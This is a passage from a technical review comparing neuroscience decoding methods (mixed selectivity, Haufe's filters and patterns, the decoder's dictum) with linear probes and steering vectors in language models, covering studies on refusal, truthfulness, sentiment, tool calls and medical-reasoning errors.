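Bernardi and colleagues recorded monkeys that already knew their task. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) examines how such an arrangement develops, using recordings of 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys from their first session with a new rule. Each monkey saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. A reward followed only blue with square or green with diamond, so it depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away on trials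 that would bring no reward.

At first the neurons responded to colour, shape and their combination in random proportions, and a decoder could read all three. Over about five weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, but the combination did not. The width of the shape, which never affected the reward, also became harder to decode. The dimensionality of the neural activity fell, and decoders for the combination generalised better across conditions.

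A neuron that signals an expected reward would also make the combination generalise, so this result alone doesn't show that the monkeys had formed an abstract code for the rule. Wójcik and colleagues therefore added two colours, pink and khaki, which had the same meaning for the coming shape as blue and green. They fitted a decoder on one pair of colours and tested it on the other, using only activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet predict the reward. Ordinary decoding of the colour's meaning was equally good at the start and the end of learning. Generalisation from one pair to the other improved with learning until it was about as good as ordinary decoding.

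The change was also visible in single neurons. Early on, a neuron's preference between blue and green was almost unrelated to its preference between pink and khaki (a correlation of −0.15, not distinguishable from zero). By the end, the correlation was 0.37. The monkeys seem to have moved from separate codes for the two pairs to a largely shared one, and a probe tested in the usual way would not have detected the change. The evidence comes from two animals, though, and Wójcik and colleagues could not follow the same neurons throughout because the electrodes moved between sessions.

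The fall in dimensionality seems to conflict with Rigotti's result, in which high dimensionality accompanied correct answers. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. Their monkeys had one rule to learn and could discard all other information, while many other experiments teach a task in parts or make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that varies only the training. Learning can also make more information readable. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2026) found that as rats learned a maze, linear readouts of their position and velocity from prefrontal cortex and hippocampus became more accurate. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, so it is probably more like an animal that must switch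 between many tasks than like Wójcik's monkeys.

Prefrontal neurons can also respond to a relation between two things and to little else. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder, 2024), monkeys saw two displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots and judged whether the numbers were the same. They learned only later which movement would report their answer. During the wait, "same" or "different" could be decoded from the neurons' activity with almost 100 per cent accuracy, but the coming movement could not. Of the 117 neurons that responded to the decision, 68 responded to no other variable tested.

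Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on the experimenter's list of variables. In Wójcik's task, a neuron that responds to the combination of colour and shape is nonlinearly mixed if the list contains only colour and shape, but pure if it also contains "reward is coming". If *a* is colour and *b* is shape, the reward variable is *c* = *ab*. Since *b* is always 1 or −1, *a* = *bc*, so a neuron that responds only to colour is a nonlinear mixture if the listed variables are shape and reward. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, add that a neuron may look pure only because nobody has tested it with other variables.

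### Combined cues and wrong turns

A study in mice provides more direct evidence that behaviour suffers when a combination is missing. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run through a virtual corridor with black or white walls. After a stretch without the cue, black walls appeared on one side and white walls on the other, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it remembered. The correct turn depended on the XOR of the remembered colour and the visible arrangement, so neither was enough on its own. The mice chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

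The combined information was strongest in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain that contributes to navigation. The average cell there carried 86 per cent less of it on error trials. The mixed cells fired about six times as much for one of the four combinations as for the others, so they resemble the neuron that fires only when *a* and *b* are both 1. About 85 per cent of the cells with information about the rewarded side also carried information about one or both of the cues.

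The average combines two kinds of failure on error trials. Some cells fired less, while others fired as if the mouse had seen a different combination of cues, and so signalled the wrong side. Fading memory partly explains this, since the cells also carried less information about the first colour. But when Kira and colleagues compared trials with equally strong memory signals, the cells still carried less information about the combination before wrong turns, so the step that combines the two cues seems to have failed as well.

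Untrained mice that ran through the same maze had much less combined information, so the mixture is not just a visual response to one wall colour after another. Silencing a large part of the retrosplenial cortex reduced accuracy to 56 per cent, close to guessing. The mice therefore needed the area, but not necessarily its mixed cells. Silencing it in the first corridor, when there was nothing to combine yet, also impaired the mice.

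Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found much less mixing when monkeys judged whether two squares had appeared in the same place. Only 8.7 per cent of 404 prefrontal neurons changed their preferred locations nonlinearly between the first square and the second. In the parietal cortex, 4.4 per cent did, about what a 5 per cent significance threshold produces by chance. Nonlinear mixing was no weaker on error trials than on correct ones, with average test statistics of 0.96 and 0.95 in prefrontal cortex.

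That comparison is weak evidence against the mouse result, because this statistic averages about 1 when there is no nonlinear mixing. The neurons showed almost no such mixing to begin with, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that its rarity may have hidden a decline. The low percentages are more informative, because they suggest that monkeys can do a demanding memory task with few neurons that mix variables nonlinearly.

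### Neurons and model units

Dimensionality and cross-condition generalisation carry over to language models better than the distinction between pure and mixed selectivity, because neither measure depends on the choice of axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so whether one of its coordinates is pure or mixed means little.

The neurons in a model's MLPs do define natural axes, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input. But they may respond to mixtures of variables for a different reason than prefrontal neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the mixing in artificial networks to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Two unrelated features can then share a neuron, even if the network never needs their combination.

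Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that brains may mix variables to make their signals more reliable, whether or not a linear readout benefits. For example, suppose four stimuli combine two shapes with two colours. A pure code represents each stimulus with one active shape neuron and one active colour neuron, while a mixed code uses a single active neuron for each combination. Changing only the colour switches one neuron off and another on in either code, so the two stimuli are equally far apart in both, but the mixed code uses half the energy. With the same energy as the pure code, it can double the squared distance between the most similar stimuli, which makes noise less likely to confuse them. A language model's activations have no such noise, so it needs this protection less.

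Without noise, it is also too easy to find labels that a linear probe can read. With 24 prompts and 4,000 coordinates, a probe can fit almost any labelling of the prompts. Measuring dimensionality as Rigotti did would require many different prompts for each condition, so that the variation among them serves as noise.

### Testing a probe on causes it has not seen

A probe fitted on examples of every cause of refusal may learn a separate pattern for each, so high accuracy on new examples of those causes doesn't show that the causes share one variable. To test for a shared variable, a researcher has to fit the probe on some causes and test it on others. The test examples must also differ only in whether the cause is present, as when the same question about a jar of coins is asked with and without the picture.

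The researcher should then repeat this, leaving out each cause in turn. Bernardi and colleagues average the results over all such choices and compare the average with what randomly placed conditions would produce. With only a few causes, one of them can easily fall on the correct side of the probe's boundary by luck.

A decoder can fail this test even when the neurons carry a shared signal. In the example with the product neuron at full strength, one neuron responded to shape regardless of colour, but the decoder still failed on blue shapes because it had also picked up a signal that was useful only for red ones. Something similar could happen with refusal. Suppose each refused request raises a shared coordinate by 1 and a coordinate specific to its cause by 2, while answered requests stay at 0. A mean-difference probe fitted on one cause gives its own refused examples a score of 5 and sets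 its threshold halfway to 0, at 2.5. Requests refused for any other reason score 1, so the probe misses them all.

AUROC would reveal the shared coordinate, because those requests still score above the answered ones. Fitting on more causes also helps, because it reduces the weight on the specific signals. With *n* causes, the training examples score 1 + 4/*n*. With five causes, the threshold is 0.9, so a new cause that scores 1 is detected. Neither method helps in the layer with three separate quantities from the start of this report, because a new cause always scores 0 there. The test can distinguish a shared quantity with additions from a set of separate ones if it includes enough causes and the researcher checks the ranking as well as the threshold.

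Fitting a probe on every known cause of refusal still makes sense if the aim is to build a detector, and a later section describes monitoring probes that failed on new kinds of data. But it leaves none for testing whether the probe has found a single variable, so that test needs a training set that omits some causes.

A probe can also generalise merely because refusals with different causes often begin with the same words. Kazei's directions acted on such an opening. A probe applied at the last token of the prompt might transfer from bombs to coins only because the model is about to write "I'm sorry" in both cases. Wójcik and colleagues faced the same problem with expected reward, and avoided it by reading the colour's meaning before the monkey could know the outcome. To check for this in a language model, a researcher could compare refusals that begin differently, or include answers that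 begin with an apology and then help.

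## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best probe is not the best steering vector

A researcher with a good probe for refusal may want to steer with it by adding the probe's weights to the activations, as steering methods often do. The first example in this report gave a reason to doubt this approach, because its probe had a large weight on a coordinate that carried no information about refusal and only cancelled noise. Brain researchers had the same problem when they read decoder weights as maps of brain function.

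### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who has to remove brain tissue without damaging a particular function. A surgeon who relied on a decoder's weights might cut in the wrong places, because a recording site without the signal can have a large weight and a site with the signal a small one. Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish two lists of numbers. The filter *w* contains the weights that turn the recorded activity *x* into an estimate of the signal, *w·x*. The pattern *a* contains the amount by which each site's activity changes, on average, when that estimate rises by one. They proved that

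*a* = Σ*w* / (*w*·Σ*w*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity. Its diagonal holds the variance of each site, and its other entries measure how much two sites rise and fall together. The denominator is the variance of the decoder's output.

Suppose a researcher wants to use two units to separate two classes, such as refused and answered requests. The class means differ by (1, 0), so only the first unit's average differs between the classes. Within each class, both units have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they share most of their noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the best weights are Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. Here they are proportional to (1, −0.9).

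The second unit gets nearly as much weight as the first, even though its mean is the same in both classes. To see what it contributes, let *d′* be the distance between the classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The AUROC is then Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Score | Distance between class averages | Variance within a class | *d′* | AUROC |
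|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| First unit − 0.9 × second unit | 1 | 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The pattern correctly shows that only the first unit differs between the classes. If both classes are equally common, the difference between them adds 0.25 to the first unit's variance over all examples. Σ*w* is then (1.25 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.44, 0), and the variance of the score is also 0.44, so *a* = (1, 0). The second weight depends entirely on the noise, so with a covariance of −0.9 the best weights would be (1, 0.9), but the pattern would still be (1, 0).

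Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated data sets with 64 recording sites, where they knew the true pattern. A strong distractor overlapped with the signal at some sites. The decoders' weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on how they fitted the decoder, but at 0.96 or higher after conversion with the formula. The weights also varied much more from one data set to the next, because the noise varied. Limiting the number of non-zero weights, which many researchers hope will make a decoder easier to interpret, didn't solve the problem.

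Neuroscientists now often use the filter and the pattern for different purposes. In *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues, 2021), linear decoders turn a patient's brain activity into sound, which requires the filters. Angrick and colleagues converted the weights into patterns to show which areas contributed. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026), Yadav, Romero and colleagues also converted weights into patterns before comparing brain regions.

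If two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one will also include sites that respond only to the other. Likewise, if the requests a model refuses often mention weapons, a refusal probe's pattern could include activity that responds only to weapons vocabulary.

Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern of the best linear probe is always proportional to the mean difference, so the formula turns the best probe into the usual steering vector. This doesn't prove that the mean difference will steer better, because a pattern describes how activity varies with a signal, not how behaviour would change if someone altered the activity. Haufe and colleagues similarly point out that experiments that control neurons with light need a model that predicts behaviour from activity.

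### Moving from the probe to the mean difference

Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a series of directions between the two, given by

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where *I* is the identity matrix and the number λ controls how much the covariance matters. In the two-unit example, this direction is (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)). It is the best probe at λ = 0. At λ = 1 it is (1, −0.45), with an AUROC of 0.87, and at λ = 10 it is (1, −0.08), with an AUROC of 0.78. As λ grows further, it approaches the mean difference.

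With a real model, λ is also needed to make the covariance matrix invertible. The matrix has thousands of rows, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than rows, so it had no inverse until they added λ to its diagonal. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class, which is 1 in the example.

They used three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and intervened a little before the middle layer of each. For truthfulness, they used 817 questions with lists of true and false answers, and for sentiment, 2,000 positive and negative reviews. They measured steering towards truth by the change in how likely a true answer was compared with the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut a review short, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones.

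Because a stronger push disturbs the model more, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of every direction until it had the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences, measured by

*K* = average over the sentences of Σ_y *p*₀(*y*) ln[*p*₀(*y*)/*p*_T(*y*)],

where *p*₀(*y*) and *p*_T(*y*) are the probabilities of the next token *y* without and with steering. *K* is zero if the predictions don't change. They allowed between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept. For comparison, changing an even choice between two words to 53 against 47 per cent gives about 0.0018.

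In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes were near λ = τ and had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. The best steering vectors were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times τ. This also held when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, although the best value of λ changed. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

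| Concept and model | AUROC of the best probe | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

The mean difference doesn't always steer better than a good probe, as the figure of 130 per cent shows. In that case, removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. The best steering direction still lay between the mean difference and the probe, at three to ten times τ.

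The best value of λ for steering depended on the experiment. With the original texts, an intermediate direction changed sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more than the mean difference did. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference at the main layer with the original texts. With matched texts, an intermediate direction beat it by 87 per cent in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference had become so weak there. Some directions also beat the mean difference at other layers, or when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activations towards a direction instead of adding it. However, the rotation may have acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences.

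### Which direction the model responds to

Sadeghi and Becker found that a simple rule predicted most of the steering results. If only the component of a push along the mean difference matters, its effect relative to the mean difference should be

(strength allowed for *w*_λ / strength allowed for Δμ) × cos(*w*_λ, Δμ).

Near the best probe, the cosine similarity with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in Llama at λ = 10τ, the rule predicted an effect 74 per cent as large as the mean difference's, and the measured effect matched. Across the whole series, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case, although the rule underestimated several effects on sentiment and most of those in Gemma.

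Given these results, the model's answers probably don't depend on the weighted sum that best detects truth, at least at this layer. If the later layers computed truthfulness with the same weights as the best probe, the probe's direction would have the largest effect for small pushes of equal length, and the mean difference would have only 0.25 to 0.46 times as much. Allowing for the probe's stronger push, it should have steered roughly three to six times as well as the mean difference. For truthfulness with the original texts, it steered only a fifth to two thirds as well. One caveat is that the truthfulness directions came from the last token of an answer, whereas the steering started before the answer.

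Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, although the two ranges overlapped in four. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer towards truth at all. The count makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because some of the 59 come from layers where steering had almost no effect. In the later layers of Gemma, for example, the mean difference hardly changed how truthful the answers were.

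The results across layers also show that a probe can still read a signal in layers where steering has little effect. In layer 10 of Llama, a push along the mean difference, one tenth as long as the activation, multiplied the odds of the true answer against the most likely false one by about 1.6. In layer 28 of 32, a push of the same relative size raised those odds by only 1 per cent, yet a probe still detected truth with an AUROC of 0.94. Steering sentiment still worked well in layer 28, probably because a late push can directly make words such as "great" more likely, while choosing a true answer depends on processing that earlier layers have already done.

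### Carrying directions from one model to another

Probes and steering vectors also convert differently from one model to another. Suppose model B represents the same information as model A but doubles the first coordinate, so that (*h*₁, *h*₂) in A becomes (2*h*₁, *h*₂) in B. The steering vector (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (½, 1) in B, because ½ × 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ gives the original score. A probe and a steering vector with the same direction in A therefore have different directions in B.

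Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their three models on neutral text. If *M*_AB maps activations from model A to model B and *M*_BA maps them back, a steering vector *v* becomes *M*_AB*v* and a probe *w* becomes *M*_BAᵀ*w*, where ᵀ means swapping the matrix's rows and columns. For truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The translated mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

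The models seem to be more alike in how these concepts can be read than in how they can be changed, but the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. AUROC can't rise above 1, so it understates losses among good probes. In the two-unit example, a probe that uses only the first unit keeps 58 per cent of the best probe's AUROC above chance but only 44 per cent of its *d′*. Measured by *d′*, Sadeghi and Becker's translated probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat the mean differences in 9 of 12 comparisons. The 12 comparisons use the same three models, and the maps fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

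### Steering towards "I don't know"

The third concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested is closer to refusal. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Their "unknown" direction was the mean difference between questions the models never answered correctly in six tries and questions they answered correctly at least once. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the direction mainly separated questions they would decline from questions they could answer.

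Steering along the vector increased "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had given the same wrong answer nearly every time. A random direction with the same side effect also had more effect on the first group of questions, but raised "I don't know" responses there by at most 9 points. The vector's effect therefore depends on how consistently the model gives another answer, so the vector doesn't simply switch the response on.

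In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama. On the uncertain errors, the probe raised "I don't know" responses by 28 points in Qwen, 18 in Gemma and 32 in Llama, while the mean difference raised them by 30, 18 and 44. The clear separation between the best probe and the best steering vector for truthfulness may therefore not carry over to refusal, though Sadeghi and Becker didn't test refusals of harmful requests.

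Judging a steering vector by its angle can be misleading. The "unknown" direction translated from Qwen to Gemma had a cosine similarity of −0.36 with Gemma's own, yet it increased "I don't know" responses by 7 points on uncertain errors, compared with 1 point for a random direction. If only the component along Gemma's direction mattered, the translated direction should have reduced those responses.

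### Tool calls and conflicting instructions

Two more studies from 2026 compared probing and steering for other decisions. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that solves problems in steps, each with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". A step headed "Code" calls an outside program. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the marker just before the heading and looked for a direction that would stop unnecessary calls. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B on 200 maths problems. All the directions had the same length.

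| Direction added | AUROC for telling "Code" from "Reasoning" | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| Mean difference, adjusted for each coordinate's variance | 0.961 | 0.41 |
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.24 |
| Random direction | 0.614 | 1.68 |

Among the three directions fitted to the real labels, those that were better for detection were worse for control. Even the probe with perfect detection was only slightly better than a random direction at preventing tool calls. Chen and colleagues gave the directions equal length but did not equalize their side effects. If this probe disturbed the model as little as Sadeghi and Becker's probes did, a fair comparison would apply it perhaps one and a half times as strongly, which probably wouldn't close so large a gap.

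Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when the developer asks for bullet points and the user asks for a numbered list. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always followed the user, but the best kind of probe predicted which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy from the model's activations just before the answer. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions were 80 per cent accurate.

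Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose four conflicts and fitted a separate probe to each. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13 per cent of its usable answers. At one steering strength, the single probes gave between 11 and 26 per cent, while the average of the four gave 40 per cent. At a higher strength, the average gave 53 per cent. The probe that best separated the outcomes across the four conflicts used the full covariance, like the best probe in the two-unit example. Steering with it reached only 16 per cent and caused refusals and repetition.

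Averaging may help because it keeps what the probes share, just as fitting one probe on several causes of refusal keeps what the causes share. With the weights from the earlier example, 1 on a shared coordinate and 2 on a specific one, a single probe has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the shared coordinate, while the average of four has 0.71. But when Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each conflict both ways round, the average had almost no effect in two of the eight cases. They didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so their results can't show whether the average beats it. The results do show that a direction made from probes can steer well, so researchers have to test a direction's effect instead of inferring it from how the direction was calculated.

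In the same study, the mean difference and the covariance-adjusted probe had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.02, hardly more than two random directions would have in this model. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, they are the pattern and the filter of one signal. Some of this difference may come from errors in estimating such a large covariance matrix. Still, a probe for refusal and a refusal direction could be almost at right angles even if the model had only one refusal variable. Comparing two kinds of refusal therefore requires calculating both directions the same way.

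### An inner product that relates the two roles

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a theory of how probes and steering vectors for one concept relate to each other. It concerns the model's last step, which compares the final activation *h* with a vector *u*_y for each possible next token *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(*h·u*_y), so

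ln [*P*("queen") / *P*("king")] = *h*·(*u*_queen − *u*_king).

The difference between the two token vectors acts as a probe for gender, because its weighted sum with *h* gives the log-odds of the female word. A steering vector for gender is a change in *h* that makes female words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts, such as whether the text is in English or French.

The model's output doesn't determine the angle between these two directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing every *u*_y with *Au*_y and *h* with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*h* leaves all the products *h·u*_y, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. In the doubling example, the weights and the push both started as (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 1. The change made them (½, 1) and (2, 1), which lowered the similarity to 0.8 without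 changing their effect.

To choose among these equivalent coordinates, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They call the resulting way of measuring angles the causal inner product. With it, the probe and the steering vector for a concept point the same way. In the model's original coordinates, their version of the theory gives

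steering vector ∝ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ × probe,

where Cov(*u*) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The formula resembles that of Haufe and colleagues, who multiply the filter by the covariance of the activity. The two would give the same answer if one covariance matrix were proportional to the inverse of the other, which need not be true. Experiments with the model LLaMA-2 supported the theory.

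This gives a reason to be wary of adding a probe's weights to an activation. In the doubled coordinates, the probe has the weights (½, 1). Adding them there has the same effect as adding (¼, 1) in the original coordinates, not (1, 1), so the result depends on the researcher's choice of coordinates. The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because it is a difference between activations and changes in the same way as they do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Cosine similarities have a fixed meaning if only rotations count as harmless changes, but not if stretching counts too.

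The theory is hard to apply to refusal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, such as "male" and "female". The closest pair for refusal might be the opening words "Unfortunately" and "Sure". A direction made from them could control only how the reply begins, as Kazei's direction did. The theory also describes the model's last step, while most experiments on refusal steer earlier layers.

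The right angles are weak evidence for the theory. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the right angles found for categories and hierarchies of concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Chance probably explains much of this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

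## Signals in language models that could be read but not used for control

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was usually a poor steering vector, but some other direction steered well. For other properties, researchers have found a working probe but no vector that steers. Three studies from 2026 report this for errors in medical reasoning, the difference between open and settled losses, and whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. A working probe alone does not show that the model represents the property, though neuroscientists have often made the same inference about brains.

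### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if a researcher can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They think the dictum is false, but they first reconstruct the four-premise argument for it.

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
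2. If a population code represents something, there must be a way to decode it.
3. A brain state represents something if it carries information about it in a form that the brain can use.
4. A linear decoder works much as the brain does when one area reads another, because a neuron can add up weighted inputs.

If all four hold, the brain can use whatever a linear decoder can read, so successful decoding is good evidence of representation.

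The fourth premise is the weak point. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear decoders, because these can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders can mislead too, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whatever its source. For example, decoders can read the orientation of a striped patch from brain scans of V1. But the scanner's voxels are much larger than the columns of neurons that respond most to each orientation, so the scans can't resolve the pattern of activity across the columns. The decoder may instead be using uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the patch. Even though V1 does represent orientation, nobody knows whether the decoder reads the same signal that the brain uses.

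Higher decoding accuracy doesn't solve the problem. One scanning study decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT, although most MT neurons respond to direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons do. Failure to decode a signal is also unreliable evidence that the signal is absent. In certain face areas of monkeys, recordings of single neurons revealed whose face the animal was seeing, but scans did not.

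The fourth premise is closer to the truth in a language model. Each MLP neuron starts from a weighted sum of the activation, and no scanner blurs the measurements. But the probe's weights need not match those of any neuron, and because the probe has thousands of coordinates to choose from, it can exploit even more of the available information than a decoder of brain scans can.

A possible defence is to require that the decoded signal also predict behaviour. In one experiment, people judged shapes while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Decoders could read the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a region further along the visual pathway. But only the decoder for the second region succeeded on correct trials and failed on errors, which suggests that people relied on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence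 but don't think it is enough, because a region can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. For example, activity in LIP predicted choices, but silencing LIP didn't change them.

They suggest deriving more specific predictions from a psychological model. For example, if people use something like the decoder's boundary to categorise objects, they should respond faster to objects that lie further from it, and two studies found this. Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, also require a functional representation to influence later processing. Researchers can test that influence in a language model by changing the activations.

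### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama 3.1 8B reason through 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions, ten times each. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were correct, Liu labelled the wrong answers "overthinking", whatever their cause. These errors look like good candidates for correction, since the model usually gets the question right.

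A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7 per cent achieved by always guessing "other". Its AUROC was 0.67, and it detected only 34 per cent of the overthinking errors. Distinguishing overthinking errors from correct answers was easier, with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on up to 1,273 new questions, including mean differences, probe weights, combinations of several directions, and pushes at up to five layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering with mean differences matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Pushing towards correct answers along the direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In the three conditions that Liu examined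 in detail, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of answers, so the pushes were not too weak to have an effect.

Each of these tests had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points. Liu calculates that 29 null results would be extremely unlikely if steering helped that much, but the tests reuse the same questions and similar vectors, so they are far from independent. The model also sampled its words with much less randomness in the steering tests, which removed most overthinking errors and left few for steering to correct. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions answered with the original randomness.

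Liu also removed the overthinking direction from the activations at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as the model corrected 131 answers but spoiled 177. If the direction carried only a sign of error, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. On a subset of 300 questions, removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 2.0 points.

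The signal did not help correct answers, but a related probe helped identify which answers to trust. It predicted correctness on the new questions with an AUROC of 0.61. When Liu discarded the 40 per cent of answers with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

### Settled losses and risky choices

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a loss they have settled by selling. Economists call this the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for it in language models. The models they tested reacted to how a gain or loss was described, but not as people do. For example, larger settled losses led to larger wagers.

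One experiment tested whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes settled from open outcomes. It computed a direction from the mean difference between the two at layer 18, over 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs and in 81 per cent of 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment.

Walsh and Barkett then added the direction while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. Gemma gave usable answers both with and without steering on about three quarters of the 648 prompts.

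| Strength (positive means "settled") | Average change in wager, francs | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

The median change was zero in every case, and wagers rose slightly whichever way the push went. Opposite pushes moved the risk level in opposite directions, but by less than a tenth of a step.

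Gemma's unsteered choices didn't follow the signal either. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in wager and 0.00 with the difference in risk. If Gemma doesn't use the signal when it bets, we have no reason to expect steering along it to change the bet.

### Seven directions in a looped model

Ouro-RLTT is a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) gave it logic puzzles and read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, leaving out replies that had already stated an answer. A linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own words.

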